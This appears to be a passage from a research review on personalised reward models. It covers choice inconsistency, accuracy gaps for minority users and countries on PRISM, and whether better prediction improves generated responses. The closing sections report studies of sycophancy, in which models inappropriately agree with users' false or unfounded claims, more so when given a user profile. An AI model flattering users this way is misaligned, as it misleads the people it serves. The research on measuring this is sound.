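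These examples come from 44 cases in which a participant gave identical responses from the same model scores 15 to 90 points apart. The team selected the cases because the scores differed, so they don't show how often such inconsistency happens. Also, 18 of the 44 were greetings, thanks or similar exchanges, about which people are unlikely to have strong feelings.

In a broader count of 683 pairs of near-duplicate items that the same participant had scored, 136 pairs (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But in about half of these 136, the two responses were not identical, so a perfectly consistent person might have scored them differently.

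Inconsistent scores also don't always mean inconsistent choices. Someone in a generous mood may score both responses 20 points higher and still prefer the same one. For predicting choices, the more useful figure would be how often people choose the same response when they see the same pair again. None of the studies described here measured this on PRISM.

### The accuracy ceiling

If that figure were known, it would limit the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach. Suppose a user has a settled preference on every pair, but each recorded choice goes against it with probability e. Assume that the errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. Two recorded choices on the same pair agree if both match the settled preference or both go against it:

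agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If repeated choices agree 80% of the time, e is about 0.113. A predictor that knew all of the user's settled preferences would then match about 88.7% of the recorded choices, and no predictor could do better.

The ceiling is lower if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose the user always makes the same choice on 60% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 40%. Repeated choices still agree 80% of the time (60% plus half of 40%), but the best possible accuracy is now also 80%. An agreement rate of 80% therefore puts the ceiling between 80% and 89%. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make the agreement rate overstate their consistency and lower the ceiling further.

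In the equal-errors case, inconsistency also makes improvements look smaller:

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × accuracy on settled preferences

With e at 0.113, a measured accuracy of 64% means that the model predicts about 68% of settled preferences. A 5-point improvement in predicting those preferences would raise measured accuracy by 3.9 points, so random errors of this size would hide only a small part of a real gain.

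The ceiling may explain the small gains on PRISM, depending on how consistent its participants are. If they would repeat 80% of their choices, a shared model with 64% accuracy would be at least 16 points below the ceiling. If they would repeat only 60%, the ceiling would be between 60% and 72%, and the shared model might already be close to it. P-GenRM's 68.1% accuracy on PersonalRewardBench suggests that the ceiling there is not much below 68%, although the benchmark's filters may have changed how consistent the remaining choices are.

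### Do individuals rank models differently?

Other evidence suggests that people's preferences differ a great deal. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each judged at least 25 pairs of answers. They ranked 20 language models by each user's votes and compared each ranking with the one based on everyone's votes. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, under which 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. They conclude that overall rankings fail to reflect most individuals' preferences.

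Random variation could produce much of the difference between users' rankings. Users asked an average of 59 distinct questions, and each comparison involved two of the 20 models, so each model had only about six comparisons per user. A win rate based on six comparisons has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so even users with identical tastes would produce very different rankings. Bradley-Terry estimates are especially unstable with so few votes, because a model that won every comparison has no finite best estimate. The same votes produced both 0.43 and 0.04, which also suggests that the result depends heavily on the method of calculation.

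A simple check would be to split each user's votes in half at random and rank the models separately on each half. If a user's two rankings agreed with each other more than with the overall ranking, the differences between users would be real.

Even when users really do differ, a model might not need to know who they are to predict their choices. A programmer and a novelist may rank models differently because some models are better at code and others at fiction. A shared reward model can account for this because it reads the prompt.

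Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' Elo ratings of the models from the topics and style of their questions. The average error, in standardised units, was 0.45, compared with 0.69 when they gave every user the average ratings. But they tested the predictor on only 18 users and chose its design using the same 18, so its error would probably be higher for other users.

### Predicting satisfaction with research reports

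In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real users of MyScholarQA, their deep-research tool. The tool searches scientific papers and writes a report that answers the user's question. It first writes a profile of the user from papers the user selects, then proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a particular topic. The user decides which proposals to accept.

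In tests with simulated users, a language-model judge given the user's profile picked the tailored proposals over generic ones in 91% to 95% of cases. In an early study, five real users liked tailored and generic proposals about equally often, around 60% of the time.

The team then interviewed 21 computer-science researchers, who used the tool for 90 minutes each. They judged the profiles, proposals and reports 1,044 times and were satisfied in 73% of cases. Their complaints included profiles that exaggerated what a user knew and proposals that were too narrow. The team's automatic measures had missed all of the nine most common problems.

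The team tested whether four language models, acting as judges, could have predicted these judgments. Each had the information the user had seen, a definition of the problem to look for, and six examples. For every output a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so always answering "satisfied" would be right about two-thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better than that. Similarly, PersonaJudge roughly matched a baseline that always predicts the annotator's most common label.

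This task is probably harder than choosing between two responses, because the judge has to decide whether a single output is good enough for a particular person, with no alternative for comparison. The judge also had that person's papers rather than a long record of their past judgments. Balepur and colleagues found that changing the number of examples made little difference, but they think a reward model trained on more of this kind of data might succeed where off-the-shelf judges failed.

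## Why accuracy differs between groups of users

Suppose that all users agree on 70% of response pairs, and that on the other 30% the same 20% of users prefer the opposite response to everyone else. A shared reward model that always predicts the majority's choice is 100% accurate for the majority and 70% accurate for the minority. Its overall accuracy is 94%, which gives little sign of the 30% error rate for the minority.

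Averages can hide improvements too. If a personalised method raises the minority's accuracy from 70% to 80% and lowers the majority's by one percentage point, overall accuracy rises by only 1.2 points. Gains of that size on PRISM could therefore come from small improvements for everyone or large improvements for a few people.

### Outvoted in the training data

One of PersonalLLM's eight simulated users agrees with the majority vote on only 33% of pairs. Dong and colleagues measured how well each method predicted each user's choices.

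| Method | Other seven users, average | Lowest of the seven | Minority user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 65% | 60% | 40% |
| Shared reward model | 77% | 58% | 35% |
| Shared model with a user label in the prompt | 79% | 69% | 36% |
| One adapter per user | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| Learned user embedding | 88% | 83% | 57% |
| Group preference optimization | 71% | 46% | 81% |
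| Three similar past pairs in the prompt | 47% | 33% | 60% |

The shared model's 35% accuracy for this user is close to the 33% that always predicting the majority's choice would give. Reversing all of its predictions would have raised its accuracy to 65%, so the private adapter's 71% is only 6 points better than this very crude correction.

The private adapter helped the minority user most reliably, but it was 2 and 5 points less accurate than the shared model for two of the others, who lost the benefit of pooled data. Learned embeddings were at least as accurate as the shared model for all eight users, but reached only 57% for the minority user. Group preference optimization was the most accurate method for the minority user but did worse than guessing for two others. The prompted model scored 60% for the minority user but 33% and 36% for two others, so it probably wasn't adapting to each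 user and may simply have tended to pick the less popular response.

The table leaves out the latent-variable method because its reported accuracy matches the shared model's for every user. Either the method learned nothing specific to individual users, or the paper repeats a row by mistake.

Learned embeddings worked much better for a larger minority with a simpler taste. Li and colleagues replaced the real choices of ten Reddit TL;DR annotators with simulated ones, in which seven annotators always chose the longer summary and three always chose the shorter. A model trained on the pooled choices was right 74.8% of the time for the majority and 25.1% for the minority. These figures add up to almost 100% because the two groups chose opposite summaries in every pair. With a learned embedding for each annotator, accuracy rose to 89.3% for the majority and 94.4% for the minority.

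Li and colleagues also tried building each annotator's embedding by combining a few shared embeddings, much as user weights combine shared scoring directions. With five shared embeddings, accuracy for the minority stayed at about 95%. With two, it fell to 51%, while accuracy for the majority fell only to 82%. Training apparently did not reliably find two suitable embeddings, since two should be enough to represent two opposite tastes.

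The personalised model did no better than the pooled one for annotators who were not in the training data, with both at about 55% accuracy. About 36% of these test pairs came from people who prefer short summaries. If the two groups' accuracies again add up to 100%, an overall accuracy of 55% implies about 70% for the majority and 30% for the minority. Learned embeddings therefore improve predictions for a minority user only once the system has some of that user's choices.

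### Groups with few users

A group's size affects how much its preferences shape a shared model. In the experiment described earlier, Kim and colleagues divided 40 simulated users into four equal groups. A model averaged from the users' separate updates adapted to each user within ten training steps. The team then repeated the experiment with 15 users in each of the two groups that prefer elementary answers and 5 in each of the two that prefer PhD-level answers.

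| Groups | Accuracy before the user's own training | After ten steps | Errors corrected in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50.4% | 93.5% | 92% |
| Unequal | 61.8% | 61.8% | 2% |

When the groups differed in size, accuracy before training on the individual user ranged from about 10% in one of the small groups to 98% in one of the large ones. The opposite preferences no longer cancelled out, so the averaged model strongly favoured the majority's choice. When it was wrong, it scored the rejected response an average of 27 points higher than the chosen one, compared with 2.3 points when the groups were equal. Ten training steps were too few to close that gap.

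The small groups had enough data to learn from. Separate models for each group averaged about 91% accuracy in both versions of the experiment, even though a group of five had only about 6,000 training pairs in total. The problem was the majority's influence on the shared model, and more training reduced it. With twice as many training rounds, the shared model reached 90.6% after ten steps, even with unequal groups. Real groups may have far fewer training pairs, and then a lack of data could matter too.

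### Leanings already in the reward model

A reward model can be more accurate for some users than for others even before it is given any of their choices. In the PersonalLLM results, the existing reward model predicted 60% to 72% of choices for each of the first seven users but only 40% for the minority user.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked for such leanings in seven open reward models, using questions from US opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages. She then measured their closeness to the percentages of a demographic group who gave each answer, on a scale from 0 (as different as possible) to 1 (identical).

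How closely a model matched people's answers depended mostly on the model. On questions built from PRISM, closeness to participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and lowest for groups defined by US citizenship (0.05). The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.

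Ranking groups by closeness can give the opposite order from ranking them by accuracy. Suppose a model gives two answers nearly equal scores, with the more popular answer slightly ahead. Its closeness is about 0.95 to a group that splits 55% to 45%, and about 0.60 to a group that splits 90% to 10%. But it correctly predicts 55% of the first group's answers and 90% of the second's. Some groups may therefore appear well represented just because their members are divided. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so the results may not hold for current reward models.

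### Disagreement and inconsistency within a group

Accuracy can also differ between groups when a model treats them all fairly. Suppose that, on a typical pair, 90% of one group prefer the same response but only 65% of another do. A group adapter makes the same predictions for everyone in a group, so even a perfect one would be right 90% of the time for the first group and 65% for the second. A per-user method could close this gap if the disagreement came from stable personal tastes, but not if members of the second group chose inconsistently, since that lowers the highest accuracy any method can reach.

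Consistency may vary with the subject as well as the person. Dong and colleagues cite survey research showing that people's answers are less stable on matters they have no strong opinion about. If younger and older people care about different subjects, either group could be harder to predict, depending on the prompts.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) found that older people were slightly more likely than younger people to rate two chatbots as tied. In their HUMAINE project, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two unnamed chatbots at once, on a topic of their choice, and picked the better one or declared a tie. People aged 18 to 34 declared a tie in 9.7% of comparisons, and those aged 55 and over in 12.5%.

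Ties of this sort would hardly affect prediction accuracy. If people who see no difference pick at random, and a model is right on 65% of the other pairs, its accuracy would be 63.5% for the younger group and 63.1% for the older one.

### What groups prefer and how well a model predicts them

HUMAINE found that people's preferences among chatbots varied more with age than with political affiliation or ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models for each demographic group and compared the results with the overall ranking. On average, a model's position shifted by 2.8 places between age groups, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth.

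Such shifts can accompany very small differences in accuracy. Suppose younger users choose chatbot A over chatbot B 55% of the time and older users do so 48% of the time. The two groups rank the chatbots in opposite orders. If the groups are the same size, a predictor that always predicts A is right 51.5% of the time, and one that predicts each age group's more common choice is right 53.5% of the time.

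The topics participants chose may also explain part of the difference between age groups, and a shared reward model can use the topic without knowing anyone's age.

### Accuracy by country on PRISM

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy for PRISM participants from seven countries. They tested two existing reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, before and after training a separate version on each country's pairs. For Tülu 3 they used LoRA, so each country had its own group adapter. The people in the test were not in the training data.

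| Country | OpenAssistant, before | After | Tülu 3, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 61.5% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
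| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 62.6% | 62.9% |

Before training, Tülu 3 is 17 points less accurate for Mexico than for Canada, but this gap may be mostly sampling error. The reported percentages fit a test set of about 122 pairs for Mexico and 346 for Canada. At roughly 20 pairs per participant, Mexico's result comes from about six people. If correct predictions cluster within people to the modest degree assumed earlier, the gap has a standard error of almost 9 points, about half its size. The largest gap among seven countries would often be that many standard errors wide even if the model were equally accurate for all of them. Mexico comes last with both models, but this is not independent confirmation because both were tested on the same pairs.

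Language is another possible cause, since PRISM's conversations are in English, which presumably isn't the first language of many participants in Chile, Mexico and Israel. But the results don't show a clear effect. Tülu 3 was about as accurate for Chile and Israel as for South Africa and New Zealand.

Training on a country's own pairs raised the OpenAssistant model's average accuracy by 3.6 points and Tülu 3's by only 0.3. Even the larger gain may come from training on PRISM data in general, since training on all users' PRISM pairs raises accuracy by 4 to 5 points over an off-the-shelf model. The comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include a model trained on another country's pairs.

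For in-context learning, the nearest equivalent is PersonaJudge's accuracy for annotators who disagreed with the majority, which was only slightly better than guessing. However, those annotators were outvoted on particular pairs and did not belong to any one demographic group.

### What demographic facts add to a user's history

Demographic facts are probably most useful before a user has made any choices. Suppose that 60% of older users and 40% of younger users prefer concise answers, and that each user follows their own taste 80% of the time. With no history, age is the best available clue to a user's taste, and a guess based on it is right 60% of the time. Once the user has chosen between a concise answer and a longer one, a guess based on that choice is right 80% of the time.

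Suppose a user has picked the concise answer once. The odds that this user prefers concise answers are 6 to 1 if the user is older and about 2.7 to 1 if younger. In both cases the best prediction is that the user will pick the concise answer again, so knowing the user's age no longer changes the prediction. Age would matter again only if the user's choices were evenly split. But a real history may contain few pairs that reveal a given preference, and age would then remain useful for longer.

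Evidence from real people also suggests that demographic facts add little. In *PEBS*, they explained almost none of the variation in how PRISM participants used the rating scale, although they could be more or less informative about choices than about use of the scale.

Elle added demographic information to reward models' prompts, for example by telling the models to answer as a woman would. Most models came no closer to the target group's opinions, and many moved further away. But nobody had trained these models to use such information.

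Li and colleagues gave a chatbot PRISM participants' demographic details and stated preferences, and compared it with versions that also had embeddings learned from the participants' choices. GPT-4o, acting as the participant, chose the versions with embeddings in 62% to 66% of 76 cases, counting ties as wins for both sides. This suggests that choices contain information missing from the profile. However, this is only indirect evidence about predicting real choices, because the test used a simulated judge and compared written responses.

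A profile may also fail to describe what guided a person's choices. *Drift* (2025), which studies personalisation from implicit preferences, gives this as one reason for using PRISM only as a qualitative benchmark.

### Remedies and their costs

Giving the minority more weight does not help much if the model still can't tell users apart. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a developer weights the two groups equally, and the shared model then guesses on the pairs on which the groups disagree. Accuracy rises from 70% to 85% for the minority but falls from 100% to 85% for the majority, and overall accuracy falls from 94% to 85%. Extra weight is more useful when it trains the model to adapt to individual users.

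This is the aim of the robust objective in Meta Reward Modeling, which gives more weight to users who are still hard to predict after the model has adapted to them. Cai and colleagues multiply each user's loss by

weight = sigmoid((user's loss − threshold) / γ)

The team sets the threshold so that about half of the users in each training batch have a loss above it. They set γ, which controls how sharply the weight changes with loss, to 0.5. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and a user whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

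On PRISM, the objective raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of unseen users from 37.2% to 37.9%. For seen users, the worst-predicted tenth gained 0.4 points. Both gains are smaller than the variation between random splits, which is about 1 point for the worst tenth.

Luck could explain much of the low accuracy for the worst tenth of users, since each user has few test pairs. Even if a method had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, the worst tenth would average about 37% accuracy with 10 test pairs per user and about 43% with 15. To check, researchers could use half of each user's test pairs to identify the hard-to-predict users, then measure those users' accuracy on the other half.

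Training can focus too much on users who are hard to predict. When Cai and colleagues concentrated on the hardest 10% of each batch instead of the hardest half, overall accuracy fell, and predictions for the worst-predicted users did not improve. A high loss can mean that a user has unusual tastes or chooses inconsistently, and giving extra weight to inconsistent choices mostly trains the model to fit noise.

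Group-debiased training changes how often the model learns from each group. Kim and colleagues drew five users in each training round, one from each group and one at random. With unequal groups, the resulting model reached 92.4% accuracy after ten steps of training on a user's own data, compared with 61.8% for ordinary sampling. For users with no history, the debiased model was less accurate than the ordinary one (55.0% against 61.8%) because it no longer followed the majority as closely.

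A developer does not need to know the groups in advance. The team's full method, FedGD, trains several models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts some of that user's held-back choices. In the simulation, it recovered all four groups exactly. Even when the team allowed it only two groups, accuracy after ten steps was 91.0%. With twice as many training rounds, though, ordinary sampling did about as well as FedGD, with both reaching about 94% after 80 steps of personal training.

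The gain on real choices was much smaller. For 34 Reddit TL;DR annotators, FedGD averaged 64.4% accuracy and ordinary averaging 63.0%. Each annotator had 50 test pairs, so each average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the team ran the comparison only once. FedGD also gained 0.9 and 1.8 points with two larger models. All these results are averages over annotators, so they don't show whether those with minority tastes benefited.

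Oh and colleagues instead trained each country's model mainly on pairs where its participants disagreed with the existing reward model. When they trained on these pairs alone, the OpenAssistant model's average accuracy fell to 46.9% and Tülu 3's to 39.1%, presumably because the models learned to reverse their earlier predictions even where these had been right.

The team then gave less weight to pairs on which the disagreement was strongest, since these are more likely to be mistakes by the participant. After tuning, the combined method averaged 63.4% with OpenAssistant, compared with 62.1% for training on all of a country's pairs. With Tülu 3, it was about 1 point worse than training on all the pairs. The largest gain was 6.7 points, or about eight test pairs, for Mexico before tuning.

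Per-user models prevent the majority's choices from outweighing a minority's, but they need enough choices from each person. Shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate toward the average, makes short histories safer to use but makes predictions worse for people who really are unusual. In *PEBS*, it improved rating predictions for 71.9% of participants and worsened them for the other 28.1%. It also has the strongest effect on people with few ratings, so if a minority group's members use a product less often, their estimates will stay closest to the majority's.

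## Whether better prediction gives users better responses

A chatbot company would use a preference predictor mainly to improve the responses its users see. It could generate several candidate responses and show the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. It could use the predictor to influence each word as the language model writes. Or it could train the language model to write high-scoring responses, as in RLHF, although doing this separately for every user would be very expensive.

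In each case the predictor has to evaluate text that the language model has just produced, but pairwise accuracy measures how well the predictor ranks finished responses collected earlier.

### Picking the best of several candidates

If the test pairs resembled the candidates, accuracy would carry over fairly well. *Test-Time Personalization* derives an approximate formula for best-of-N sampling:

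expected quality = average quality + ρ × σ × c × √(ln N)

N is the number of candidates, σ is how much their quality varies, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the predictor's scores and true quality. If scores and quality both follow bell curves, a predictor that ranks 65% of candidate pairs correctly has a correlation of about 0.45. The best of 30 candidates would be about 2.0 standard deviations above average in quality, while this predictor's pick would be about 0.9 above.

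Real reward models did much worse on the paper's task of writing titles for scholarly articles. A shared model's picks were no better than random, even though its scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with quality. On 46% of queries, its scores correlated negatively with quality among the candidates, so it tended to pick a bad title. Presumably it had learned which articles are easy to title, which doesn't help it choose between titles for the same article.

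On product reviews, separate reward models for each user had a slightly higher average correlation than the shared model (0.43 against 0.40), but they picked worse responses. For a quarter of users, the correlation was below 0.1 because the model gave nearly every candidate the same score.

The paper's remedy is to have each user's model predict a variance as well as a score, so that training gives less weight to examples the model can't explain. With 30 candidates, these models achieved 51% to 84% of the possible gain on five writing tasks. However, the experiments used the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories, and every training candidate had a numerical score for its similarity to the user's own text, so the models had far more information than 5 to 15 choices provide.

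In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found similar failures with larger pools. They generated 64 candidates per prompt on nine datasets and gave four general reward models the user's profile. The best of the four achieved at most 23% of the possible gain on any dataset, and less than 12% on eight of them. A ranker with 2.8 million parameters, trained on candidates from the same language model, did better on all nine. One of the reward models, with 8 billion parameters, did better still after fine-tuning on those candidates. Training on such candidates therefore seems to matter more here than the predictor's size.

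### Guiding the model as it writes

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied reward-guided decoding, which avoids generating a whole pool of candidates. At each step, the system takes the language model's most likely next tokens and chooses the one with the highest

log(probability under the language model) + λ × reward

where λ sets the predictor's influence. The predictor has to score an unfinished response, although most reward models learn from complete ones. After "Block out", for instance, it can't know whether the schedule will suit a user who works best at noon.

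To test whether prediction accuracy carries over to this combined score, Rezk and colleagues applied the score to existing preference pairs and measured how often the chosen response scored higher, which they call policy accuracy. The table shows results for a version of Reddit TL;DR in which each user has one of two style preferences.

| Method | Reward model alone | Combined score, 135M language model | Combined score, 1.7B language model |
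|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| One small network per user | 76.8% | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Shared reward model | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| Inferred latent variable | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| Language model with no reward | – | 62.0% | 64.6% |

LoRe kept nearly all of its accuracy, but the other methods in the table fell below the accuracy of the language model alone. Part of that drop may be because the combined score adds up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, which penalises long responses, while the score without a reward averages them.

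Across methods, Kendall's τ between the two kinds of accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the language model. Kendall's τ is the share of method pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 0.08 means they agree on about 54% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. On PRISM, τ was 0.17 to 0.29.

These correlations are uncertain because the TL;DR comparison has only eight methods. If there were no true relationship, τ would have a standard error of about 0.29, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The PRISM test used one pair from each of 139 users, so each policy accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The results still show that a developer can't safely assume the most accurate reward model will be the best guide for generating responses.

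### Pref-LaMP: users' own texts as the standard

Policy accuracy is still measured on existing responses. To evaluate newly generated responses, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. In each preference pair, the chosen response is the researcher's own title and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper. The dataset has 485 training users and 126 new users, with about 49 pairs each. After adapting to a new user, each method helps a language model write a title, which the team compares with the user's own.

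The main measure is ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between two texts from 0 to 100. The table shows ROUGE-1 for Qwen2.5 language models of four sizes, together with each reward model's pairwise accuracy.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Guided by a shared reward model | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
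| Guided by LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guided by PReF | 51.5% | 40.9 | 45.3 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| Eight random past pairs in the prompt | – | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Eight similar past pairs in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The shared reward model and LoRe differ by almost 20 points in accuracy, but their ROUGE-1 scores are within 0.03 points of each other at every size. Even PReF, whose predictions are little better than guessing, scores within half a point of them. The most likely explanation is that guidance produced almost the same titles with every reward model, perhaps because the rewards were too weak to change many words. In that case, the experiment shows that this form of guidance failed, but not that a more accurate predictor would be useless in a system that made better use of it.

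The pairs also don't measure personal taste very well. The shared model picks the right title 85% of the time without any information about the author, so the right choice in most pairs can't depend much on who wrote them.

The team also used each reward model to score the outputs it had guided, a common evaluation method. With the 7B language model, the shared reward model scored its guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 had risen by only half a point. Guidance selects for high scores from the reward model, so that same model is almost guaranteed to score the guided titles higher.

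In-context learning did best among models with at least 3 billion parameters. With similar past pairs in its prompt, the 7B model beat the best reward-guided method by 2.9 points, although prompted models had mostly been the least accurate at predicting choices in the earlier comparisons. At 0.5 billion parameters, adding past pairs to the prompt made the titles slightly worse.

Pref-LaMP probably favours in-context learning, because the chosen responses in the prompt are the author's own titles. Researchers often reuse terms from one paper to the next, and a language model can copy them. A chatbot user's history, however, contains responses that the user picked but didn't write. The result is therefore good evidence that showing a model someone's writing helps it imitate them, but weaker evidence that showing it which chatbot answers they liked helps it give them better answers.

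### What word overlap misses

ROUGE can also give a higher score to the worse text. Suppose an author's title is "Predicting user choices from short histories". "Forecasting individual preferences with few examples" means nearly the same but scores 0 because it shares no words with the title. "Predicting short histories from user choices" reverses the meaning but scores 100. ROUGE-L, which accounts for word order, would still give it 50.

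Different overlap measures often give different candidates the top score. Ma, Zhang and Zhao compared ROUGE-L with BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words, on pools of 64 candidates. The top candidate was the same under both measures in only 12% to 37% of pools, depending on the dataset. Ma, Zhang and Zhao trained their small ranker only on ROUGE-L, but it also beat the general reward models on BLEU, so it had learned more than the quirks of ROUGE-L.

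Pref-LaMP's main result also holds on BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings instead of their shared words. In-context learning with similar past pairs came first again, with 72.2 for the 7B model against 70.8 for the shared reward model. But both measures compare the output with a single text, and its author might have liked another title just as much. People may also want a chatbot to write differently from how they write.

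### Does Personalized RewardBench predict results in use?

*Personalized RewardBench*, the test by Ma and colleagues described earlier, needs no reference text because each question comes with a list of what the person wanted the answer to cover. When given the list, Gemini 3 Flash picked the response written to cover those points in 98% to 99% of cases, far more often than any model did without the list.

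Some of the accuracy without the list may come from writing style. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the intended response 61% to 65% of the time.

The team then tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of the responses it helps produce. They had six general reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and also trained the language model separately against each reward model. Another language model scored the resulting responses from 0 to 1 against the person's list. The table shows averages across three subjects.

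| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork, 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The most accurate reward model gave the best results in both uses, but the least accurate came second. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training. Ma and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will perform in practice, partly because these correlations were higher than PersonalRewardBench's, which were between 0.03 and 0.14.

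Six models are too few to support that conclusion. Without the smallest InternLM2 model, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90, so one model largely determines the result. None of the six had any information about the user, so the test doesn't show whether a personalised predictor that scores well would give users better responses.

Using any of the six reward models to pick the best of 16 candidates gave better responses than the original model's, but training against two of them gave worse ones. Ma and colleagues had switched off the penalty that normally keeps the trained model close to the original, which probably made worse responses more likely.

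### What people think of personalised responses

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), three human annotators compared generic responses with responses that drew on facts about real chatbot users. Five language models wrote the responses, using only facts that most annotators had considered relevant. Even so, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones.

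Language models acting as judges gave the personalised responses higher ratings than people did. Several judges favoured responses that openly mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but these mentions made almost no difference to people's ratings. Reward models trained on the annotators' ratings produced scores that had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, that corresponds to ranking about 60% of pairs correctly.

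The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, who might have valued the personal touches more. In the test by Singh and colleagues, people judged for themselves and usually preferred the personalised model's responses. That model had also learned from users' choices rather than from facts about them.

### Losses in safety and reasoning

Fitting a predictor to one user can damage its other abilities. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, and fine-tuned it on individual users' pairs. They tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark that includes pairs with a safe and an unsafe response. Accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after fine-tuning on the simulated users of P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, but hardly changed after fine-tuning on the real annotators of Reddit TL;DR.

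Forgetting can't easily explain the whole pattern. Models often forget abilities that new training data doesn't exercise, but summaries of Reddit posts don't exercise safety judgements either. The damage seems greater when users' tastes are further from what the model had already learned. The test covered only the reward models, so it is unclear how much less safe the resulting responses would be. A company could limit the risk by checking safety with a separate model that users' choices can't alter.

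### Sycophancy

Even a perfect predictor could make responses worse if users choose answers that flatter them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, called sycophancy, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification.

People chose the more agreeable response only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, they chose the more agreeable response in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points; the other pairs did not differ in agreeableness. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH data and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But on false or unfounded moral claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people chose the less agreeable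 response slightly more often. What a predictor learns about flattery therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

Automated judges can also push models towards inappropriate agreement. The team chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They then trained a small language model with judges that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement from 36.9% to 39.9% on average. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

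Personal information in the prompt had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular simulated user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. It rose for all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on whose profile it was. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the total increase fell to 2.4 points.

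The messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so ordinary users would probably see a smaller effect. The experiment also used profiles and conversations rather than lists of past choices. A list of past choices could make the model more or less sycophantic. If a user often picks responses that correct them, for example, the list would be evidence that they don't want flattery.
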